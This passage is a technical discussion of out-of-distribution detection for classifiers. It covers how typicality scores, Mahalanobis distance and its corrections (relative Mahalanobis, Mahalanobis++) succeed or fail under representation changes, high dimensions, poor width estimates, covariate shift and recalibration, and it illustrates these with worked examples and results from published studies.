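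| Input | Original typicality | New position | New typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| −20 | 0.0025 | Almost 0 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | Almost 1 | 0.25 |

In the new representation, no threshold separates the distant inputs from the ambiguous one at 2. The change is invertible in principle, so the information is still there, but typicality no longer reflects it well. A layer that squashes large values, such as a sigmoid, can have a similar effect.

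Rotating or shifting the whole feature space leaves Euclidean distances unchanged, and rescaling all coordinates equally leaves typicality unchanged if η is estimated again. Invertible linear changes do not affect Mahalanobis distance if the means and covariance are recalculated. Changes that bend the space can alter either distance.

These results limit what can be guaranteed without assumptions about the representation, but they do not mean that trained networks usually arrange their features so unhelpfully. Distance often works because training normally brings members of a class together. Still, calling an input unfamiliar because it is far from a prototype assumes that distances in that feature space reflect the differences that matter.

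Density ratios, such as the one in the best deferral rule of Franc and colleagues, avoid the problem because a change of representation divides the densities of familiar and OOD inputs by the same slope, which cancels. But someone still has to specify or estimate the density of OOD inputs.

Le Lan and Dinh examine a machine-learning test also called "typicality", which is different from the typicality of possibilistic clustering. The test accepts inputs whose log density is close to the average over the familiar data, so it can reject points with unusually high density. It fails in the same way as a density threshold when the representation changes.

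### Errors in the features and errors in the score

Distances and logits do not directly measure whether an input came from a new source. Li and colleagues also tested how much this matters, and tried to separate errors caused by missing information from errors caused by using the available information badly.

Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and three sets of unfamiliar images. For each pair of network and image set, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar feature vectors. Unlike a real detector, this classifier saw examples of the unfamiliar images during training, but it still made many mistakes on the harder sets. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible and attribute it to features that do not distinguish the two groups.

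That description is too strong for a linear classifier. If unfamiliar inputs surrounded a known class on all sides, a straight boundary could not separate the two, but distance from the prototype could separate them perfectly. The test therefore gives a useful estimate of how much information is missing, but it does not set a strict limit on every possible score.

A second test measured the harm from irrelevant features. Li and colleagues used both familiar and unfamiliar images to find the main directions in feature space, then kept the number of directions, between 32 and 256, that gave Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers tested, it removed almost all the error that had appeared avoidable based on the linear classifier's results. The features therefore contained useful information that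 the ordinary distance obscured, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts.

A deployed system cannot use this method without examples of the unfamiliar inputs it will meet. Directions chosen to detect one set also worked badly on others. The best 32 for ImageNet-OOD, a set of objects outside the 1,000 training classes, made it harder to detect textures and the plants and animals in iNaturalist.

Li and colleagues improved detection with a simpler change to the distance. Using features from a ResNet-50, they gradually replaced the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance with the identity matrix, which moved the score towards Euclidean distance. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step, even though the fit to the familiar data became worse. This is mildly encouraging for typicality based on Euclidean distance, but the experiment covered only one network and one set of unfamiliar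 images.

A worse description of the familiar data can give better detection, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones around 2, both with variance 1. Typicality for a prototype at 0 has an AUROC of about 86%. Moving the prototype far to the left raises this to 92%. With the prototype at 0, a familiar input at −2 looks unusual, although unfamiliar inputs almost never occur there. The best prototype for detection depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie.

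Kaur and colleagues give another example of a single score leaving information unused. In their test with two crescent-shaped classes, all the scores used the same two-dimensional features. Comparing each input with the main direction of each class detected 80.91% of the outliers but missed those near the boundary between the classes. Measuring disagreement among the labels of neighbouring training points detected only 15%, but these included outliers near the boundary. Combining these two scores with two others detected almost every outlier, so the features had kept nearly all the information needed.

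Combining scores did not help as consistently on ImageNet. Li and colleagues added softmax confidence to Mahalanobis distance and found that the sum improved texture detection for some networks but gave no clear benefit on the other datasets. A combination can correct errors in the scores only where the features distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

They also tested two ways of using unfamiliar examples in training:

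- **Low confidence on extra images.** A CIFAR-10 network trained to have low confidence on a collection of other images became better at detecting most sets of new classes, but not handwritten digits. Its accuracy on familiar classes in altered or differently sourced images fell by more than ten percentage points.
- **An extra "unknown" class.** A network learned keyboards and porcupines as known classes, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown class. It then recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

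Li and colleagues show convincingly that good detection on one set does not guarantee it on another. A distance that reliably identifies faulty cameras and irrelevant photographs can still prevent errors, even if it cannot distinguish a new species from a familiar one. The system's users need to know which of these cases it covers.

### Features from large pretrained models

A network trained on more varied images may learn more features and so keep differences that a classifier trained on fewer classes would discard. "The Familiarity Hypothesis" tests this on a small scale with CIFAR-100, using ten known classes and ten unknown ones. It compares a network trained only on the known classes with one trained on those plus the remaining 80. The additional classes raised the AUROC of the largest logit from 75.7% to 88.6%. Mahalanobis distance improved only from 54.0% to 58.8%, so richer features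 were not enough to make distances reliable.

Li and colleagues tested much larger models. One was DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a vision model that learned from an internet-scale collection of images without labels. The table compares its FPR95 with that of an ordinary ResNet-50, with ImageNet as the familiar data:

| Network and score | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, largest softmax probability | 77.4% | 66.2% |
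| ResNet-50, largest logit | 80.4% | 54.4% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14, largest softmax probability | 56.2% | 48.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14, largest logit | 44.8% | 34.4% |

The larger model accepted far fewer unfamiliar images, but even at its best it accepted almost half of those in ImageNet-OOD. The linear classifier with access to unfamiliar examples still had an AUROC below 95% on the larger model's features. Six practical scores, including Mahalanobis distance and the energy score, all did worse than this classifier.

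Pretraining data can make a test easier by including the supposedly unfamiliar images. Across 54 models, Li and colleagues found that detection generally improved with accuracy on ImageNet. For some of the best models, however, detection on ImageNet-OOD jumped with almost no gain in accuracy. These models had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes. Their results therefore show how well a model detects images outside its current classes after training on similar images, rather than how it would respond to something entirely new.

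Even with better features, we also have to choose which ones to use. For the large models, selecting the best directions for Mahalanobis distance closed much of the gap between the practical scores and the linear classifier. Someone building a typicality detector on pretrained features could select directions using a few examples of the inputs they expect. They would then need to test the detector on other kinds of unfamiliar input, because the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made textures harder to detect.

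## Failures that come from distances, widths and shifting data

A detector can miss an unfamiliar input even when the network's features preserve what makes it different. Typicality reduces the feature vector to a single distance, and when the vector has hundreds of numbers, a large change in one barely alters that distance. The width parameter η may also be poorly suited to some classes, and familiar inputs may change after the system goes into use.

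### Distances in many dimensions

Suppose a class follows a normal distribution around its prototype, with p independent features that each have a variance of 1. The squared distance of a member from the prototype is then a sum of p squares, with an average of p and a standard deviation of √(2p). If η is the average squared distance and m = 2, typicality is

t = 1 / (1 + d²/p).

In 1,000 dimensions, d²/p averages 1 and has a standard deviation of about 0.045. Near 1, typicality changes a quarter as fast as d²/p, so members score about 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.011.

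Now suppose a new class differs only in the first feature, which averages 5 instead of 0. A value of 5 there would be extremely rare in the known class. But it adds only about 25 to a squared distance of about 1,000, which lowers typicality to 0.494, a change of about half a standard deviation. In two dimensions, the same shift lowers typicality to about 0.07:

| Dimensions | Range of the middle 95% of members | Typicality after the shift | AUROC for the new class |
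|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 to 0.98 | 0.07 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.33 to 0.75 | 0.23 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.44 to 0.57 | 0.45 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.49 | 65% |

The first feature alone would separate the two classes almost perfectly in every row. Changing η or m does not help. The example is deliberately unfavourable, because real features are correlated and a new class often differs in many of them at once.

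An input exactly at the prototype has a typicality of 1, but in 1,000 dimensions even the most typical of a million members would score about 0.56.

### Typical sets

The members of this class lie in a thin shell around the prototype, at a distance of about 31.6 with a standard deviation of 0.7. The density is highest at the centre, but the shell has so much more volume that practically all members fall there.

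Information theorists call such a region a typical set. Laine and Tomlin (2020), in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, define it as the inputs, or batches of inputs, whose average negative log density is close to its expected value, the entropy. For the Gaussian class, the negative log density is d²/2 plus a constant, so the typical set is the shell. The centre lies outside it, although possibilistic clustering gives the centre the highest typicality.

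A two-sided test flags inputs that score unusually high or unusually low. In the example, accepting typicalities between 0.479 and 0.522 keeps 95% of the members and rejects the centre. Conformal p-values can also flag both extremes if the system scores each input by how far its typicality lies from the median typicality of familiar inputs.

This could matter for blank or damaged images, because a network may respond weakly to them. Suppose the feature vector of a black image lies 10 units from a prototype. Its typicality is then 0.91, so a one-sided threshold accepts it as an excellent match, while a two-sided test flags it.

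A two-sided test does not detect the shift along one axis, because 0.494 is well inside the accepted range. Large and small differences can also cancel out. For example, an input with a value of 31.6 in one feature and 0 in all the others has a typicality of 0.50, like an average member.

Averaging over a batch makes the test more sensitive. If 100 inputs all come from the shifted class, their average typicality is still about 0.006 too low, but the standard deviation of the average is only 0.0011. The error limit that Laine and Tomlin prove for the typical-set test likewise applies only to sufficiently large batches. Researchers proposed that test for learned densities in 2019 and, as Laine and Tomlin note, found that it still performed poorly in some cases.

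### Widths that do not fit the classes

Because the shells are thin, small errors in width matter more when there are many dimensions. Suppose two equally common classes, far apart in 1,000 dimensions, have standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 in every feature. With a shared η equal to their average squared distance, 1,220, members of the narrow class score about 0.55 and members of the wide class about 0.46. A threshold that accepts 95% of all familiar inputs rejects about 10% of the wide class and almost none of the narrow class.

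The detector then accepts far too many unfamiliar inputs around the narrow class. An unfamiliar input there would need a shift of about 23 standard deviations along one axis before the system flagged it more often than not. If each class had its own width, the required shift would be about 8.6 standard deviations.

A single width also fails when a class contains several groups. If half of a class lies at 0 and half at 4, its average is 2 and its η is 4. Every member has a typicality of 0.5, while an input at 2, where there are no members, has a typicality of 1. More prototypes would help, but the algorithm still has to place them correctly.

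Laine and Tomlin show how hard it can be to fit a mixture with one component per group. They generated data from 20 well-separated Gaussian groups in 100 dimensions, then fitted 20-component mixtures from random starting positions. In each of five runs, the fitted mixture used only about 12 components to explain the data, so some components had to cover more than one group and the empty space between them.

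Almost all the true data fell in the typical set of each fitted mixture, so a check on familiar inputs would not have revealed a problem. But only about 40% of the points drawn from each fitted mixture fell in the typical set of the true distribution. Laine and Tomlin propose fitting several models and accepting an input only if it is typical under all of them. This helps when the models' errors differ, as they largely did here, but not when all the models include the same region where there is no true data.

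### Too few examples and outliers in the training data

Tajwar and colleagues attributed the weaker results of Mahalanobis distance on small training sets to the difficulty of estimating a covariance matrix. With too few examples, the estimated spread is much too small in some directions, and dividing by it exaggerates differences there.

Suppose a class follows a normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions and there are 2,000 training examples. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of those examples from their mean is almost exactly 1,000, whatever the true covariance is. For new members of the same class, it is about 2,004. With η = 1,000, the training examples have a typicality of about 0.50 and new members about 0.33, so a threshold based on the training examples would reject almost every new member. With 10,000 examples, new members would score about 0.47, which is still clearly below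 0.50 given that the scores have a spread of only 0.011.

Setting the threshold on held-out examples corrects the false-alarm rate but not the errors in the distances themselves. A single covariance matrix shared by all classes can be estimated from more examples, but this requires assuming that every class has the same shape.

Mislabelled examples have the opposite effect because they increase η. Suppose 1% of a class's training examples belong to another class, 100 standard deviations away in the 1,000-dimensional example. These examples have squared distances of about 11,000, which raise η from 1,000 to about 1,100. At a threshold that rejects 5% of a clean class, the detector then usually misses shifts along one axis of up to about 13.5 standard deviations, compared with 8.6 before.

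The median squared distance would barely change, so it would give a safer width here. The adaptive method of Xenaki and colleagues averages ordinary distances instead of squared ones, which would roughly halve the effect of the mislabelled examples. But the user has to tune a constant α in their width formula. If α is much too small, the widths become so large that every prototype moves to the overall average, and if it is much too large, prototypes can settle where there is no real cluster.

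### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found that shared features can hide a new class in real networks too. They split the squared Mahalanobis distance into a sum over uncorrelated directions,

M = Σ_i l_i²/λ_i,

where l_i is the input's difference from the class mean in direction i and λ_i is the variance of familiar inputs in that direction. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, unfamiliar CIFAR-10 images were clearly farther from the class means in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the remaining directions, familiar and unfamiliar images were about equally far away. Those directions contributed so much to the sum that the AUROC was only about 75%.

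Their correction fits one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the labels. The relative distance for class k is

R_k = M_k − M_0,

where M_k is the squared distance to class k and M_0 is the squared distance to the overall mean, using the overall covariance. In directions where all the classes have the same mean, the two terms nearly cancel. Ren and colleagues simulated a new class that differed from the known ones in only one of many dimensions. Plain distance detected it with an AUROC of 83.13%, and relative distance with 100%.

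For example, suppose two classes have prototypes at 0 and 4 in the first of 1,000 features, a mean of 0 in all the others, and a variance of 1 within each class in every feature. In the first feature, the overall mean is 2 and the overall variance is 5. An input at −5 has a relative distance of 25 − 49/5 = 15.2 from the class at 0, while members of that class at 0 and −2 have relative distances of −0.8 and 0.8. The other 999 features cancel, so they no longer hide the difference between the input and the class members.

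But the correction can also cause unfamiliar inputs to be missed. If an input has a value of 100 in the second feature, this adds 10,000 to both M_k and M_0, so the relative distance does not change. A broken sensor that affected only that feature would go unnoticed. Relative distance is therefore better suited to detecting new classes that differ from the known classes in the same directions as the known classes differ from each other. It no longer guarantees that the score falls as an input moves far away, regardless of direction.

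The benefit also depended on how the network had been trained. These are some of the AUROCs that Ren and colleagues report for images, genomic sequences and requests outside the intents that a system supports (CLINC):

| Network | Test | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Largest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 74.91% | 81.01% | 80.14% |
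| Trained from scratch | Genomic sequences | 53.10% | 68.98% | 66.53% |
| Pretrained BERT | CLINC requests | 75.48% | 91.98% | Not available |
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 94.42% | 93.09% | 92.30% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | CLINC requests | 97.92% | 97.62% | 96.99% |
| Fine-tuned BERT | Genomic sequences | 55.87% | 72.04% | 72.02% |

The correction helped greatly with the pretrained language model, but after fine-tuning on the known classes, plain distance was slightly better on CLINC. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes many of the features that do not distinguish classes. Training does not always do this, and detection of unfamiliar inputs can get worse as a classifier improves. As the genomics network continued training from scratch, its test accuracy rose from 82.20% to 85.71%, while the AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance fell from 66.19%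 to 53.10%.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) instead adjusts the covariance matrix, which improved near-OOD detection with both the plain and the relative distance. Subtracting the background, as the relative distance does, therefore does not correct every error in the covariance.

### Mahalanobis distance with normalised features

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, trace another fault to the lengths of the feature vectors. If a class were Gaussian, its members' vectors would have nearly the same length, for the same reason that distances from the prototype concentrate. But in a SwinV2 image classifier with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, the lengths varied widely within and between classes.

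A shared covariance matrix is inaccurate when the spread of feature vectors differs between classes. If one class has feature vectors twice as long as another's and its spread grows in proportion, its variance is four times as large. In the SwinV2 network, inputs with short vectors had small Mahalanobis distances whether they were familiar or not. Many unfamiliar images had short vectors, so the detector accepted them as familiar.

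The correction, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length before estimating the class means and covariance, and does the same to each new input. Müller and Hein tested it on 44 ImageNet classifiers with five sets of unfamiliar images. The table shows the average FPR95 over the five sets, so lower is better:

| Network | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 networks | 42.5% | 34.9% |
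| SwinV2-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| ViT-B, trained with the "augreg" recipe | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| EVA02-L, the best result overall | 19.7% | 17.7% |

Normalising the features improved the plain distance for 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions used the "augreg" recipe, a combination of data augmentation and regularisation, and their feature vectors already had lengths close to what a Gaussian would produce. This supports the diagnosis, because these two networks lacked the fault that normalising corrects. Normalising helped relative distance less, reducing its average FPR95 from 41.8% to 38.9%.

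These results are more convincing than a test on a single network because they cover a wide range of networks. The improvement also applies to typicality computed with a common width and the same normalised features. As with the nearest-neighbour score, the drawback is that normalising discards the length of a feature vector as evidence.

The method also corrected a failure on artificial images. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) tested detectors on 17 kinds of simple image, including plain black, white and grey ones, which a covered lens or faulty camera could produce. With a ConvNeXt network, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every black, white and grey image as familiar, while a detector using the largest softmax probability accepted none of them.

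Bitterwolf and colleagues count a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of the images. Müller and Hein later found that plain Mahalanobis distance failed 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 tests on three networks, while Mahalanobis++ failed none.

### New classes that remain typical

Near-OOD classes remain difficult even for strong detectors. Bitterwolf and colleagues built the NINCO dataset to measure this difficulty accurately. They collected 5,879 images from 64 new classes and inspected each one to make sure it contained no object from a known class.

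Their best detector overall combined Mahalanobis distance with a pretrained vision transformer. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it still accepted most images from several new classes:

| New class | Known class that causes confusion | Share accepted as familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | Sea lion | 98% |
| Cat-faced spider | Barn spider | 91% |
| Donut | Bagel | 84% |
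| Chicken quesadilla | Burrito | 73% |
| Spaghetti bolognese | Carbonara | 69% |

The fur seal images contain enough information to recognise the animal. A vision transformer trained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection, which has a fur seal class, labelled 92% of them correctly and only 6% as sea lions. This shows that a network of this type can learn the distinction when its training labels separate the two animals. It does not prove that the detector's own features kept the information, because the two networks had different final training.

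Older tests can make detectors look worse than they are, because some of the images they treat as unfamiliar show objects from known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked 400 random images from each of several popular out-of-distribution (OOD) sets and found known objects in 59.5% of the usable images from Places, 25.6% from Textures and 4.9% from OpenImage-O. For example, a picture in the "striped" category of Textures might show a zebra, which is a known class. The test would count a detector as wrong for correctly accepting that picture.

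Removing these images more than halved FPR95 in some cases, and it helped Mahalanobis distance more than softmax. In SSB-hard, one of the five sets that Müller and Hein used, 41.6% of the images checked contained known objects. A perfect detector set to accept 95% of familiar images would still have an FPR95 of about 40% on such a set. Mahalanobis++ with SwinV2-B had an FPR95 of 62.0% on SSB-hard, which therefore overstates its failures. Its 31.3% on NINCO is more reliable.

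People can also defeat such detectors by deliberately choosing inputs that look typical. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) examines this weakness.

### A new camera and a new class

A harmless change in how the data are collected can lower typicality more than a new class does. In the 1,000-dimensional example, suppose a new camera raises every feature by 0.3 standard deviations without changing what the photographs show. This adds 90 to the average squared distance, while the new class, which differs by five standard deviations in one feature, adds 25. A threshold that flags 5% of the original familiar inputs would flag about 63% of familiar inputs from the new camera but only 14% of inputs from the new class.

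Researchers call a change of style or recording conditions a covariate shift, and the arrival of new classes a semantic shift. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) compares the two using images of each kind that look about equally similar to ordinary ImageNet photographs. Recent detectors, including the energy score, were clearly better at detecting known classes in a changed style than new classes in the usual style. This difference seemed smaller for the largest softmax probability.

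In one example from that study, three recent detectors each scored a familiar image higher than 99% of the images from new classes. After a modest covariate shift, the image scored higher than only 83.7%, 61.6% and 61.4% of them, although its true class and the network's prediction had not changed. This is a single image, and the study did not compare cameras.

Adding unfamiliar images to the training data can make the problem worse. Peng and colleagues explain that if these images come from a different collection than the familiar ones, a network may learn superficial differences between the two collections instead of differences between classes. The network can then perform well on test images from those two collections and badly on images from others.

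Deferring on images from the new camera is useful if the classifier is less accurate on them, even though every class is familiar. A typicality score cannot show whether accuracy has fallen, so someone has to measure it on labelled images from that camera.

### When recalibration absorbs the novelty

Recalibrating the threshold on recent inputs corrects a surge in false alarms if those inputs are all familiar, but if some come from a new class, the system may then accept that class as normal.

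Suppose the system always sets its threshold to flag the lowest-scoring 5% of recent inputs, and a new class scores lower than every familiar input. When the new class makes up 2% of inputs, the system flags all of it. At 10%, it flags only half, and at 50% only a tenth. The number of alarms stays the same, so monitoring it would not show that the new class had grown.

Updating the prototypes and widths can hide a new class even if the threshold stays fixed. Suppose a class centred at 0 has variance 1 and η = 1, and new inputs arrive at 3, where typicality is 0.1. If these inputs make up 20% of the data in the next update and the system assigns them to this class, the prototype moves to 0.6 and η rises to 2.24. Typicality at 3 then rises to 0.28, enough to pass a threshold of 0.2.

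Streaming methods are especially vulnerable to this because they are designed to follow change. In the moving sine-wave experiment of Dale and colleagues, the weight of each point in the estimates of centre and spread halved about every seven points. Every new point also starts as its own structure, so an input scored after the update has a typicality of 1 in the structure it has just created. These choices suit clustering, but a detector based on the same algorithm would have to score each input before the update. Even then, repeated inputs from a new class could build up structures of their own.

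Selecting familiar inputs automatically does not fully solve the problem. Peng and colleagues describe earlier methods that cluster labelled and unlabelled images together during training. If one known class makes up a large enough share of a cluster, every unlabelled image in the cluster receives that class's label. Images from a similar new class can therefore get the wrong label, which the network then trains on. Because early features are poor and each round builds on the last, these errors can accumulate. Peng and colleagues reduce this risk by discarding uncertain images, but this would not remove a fur seal image that scores like a sea lion.

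A safer approach is to have people label a random sample of recent inputs and to recalibrate only on those they confirm as familiar. The sample must include inputs the system accepted, because a new class with high typicality would never appear among the deferred ones. Before a planned change of camera, operators can photograph known objects with the new camera and calibrate on those images.

A test on a whole batch can sometimes find a new class whose members all look typical. Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies* that distance-based methods suit anomalies in the extreme tails of the normal data, but that most current methods fail when anomalies are rare or lie among normal inputs. Averaging typicality over the batch detects such anomalies poorly. In the 1,000-dimensional example, if 1% of a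 batch came from the shifted class, the batch would need more than 30,000 inputs before the average fell by one standard deviation.

The SPARKER method compares a batch of inputs with a reference set that contains no anomalies. It uses a few Gaussian kernels, which move during training to regions where the batch has more or fewer inputs than expected from the reference set. An unusual number of images near the sea lion prototype could therefore raise an alarm even if each image looked typical. An increase in photographs of real sea lions would have the same effect, so a person would still have to look at the images from that region.
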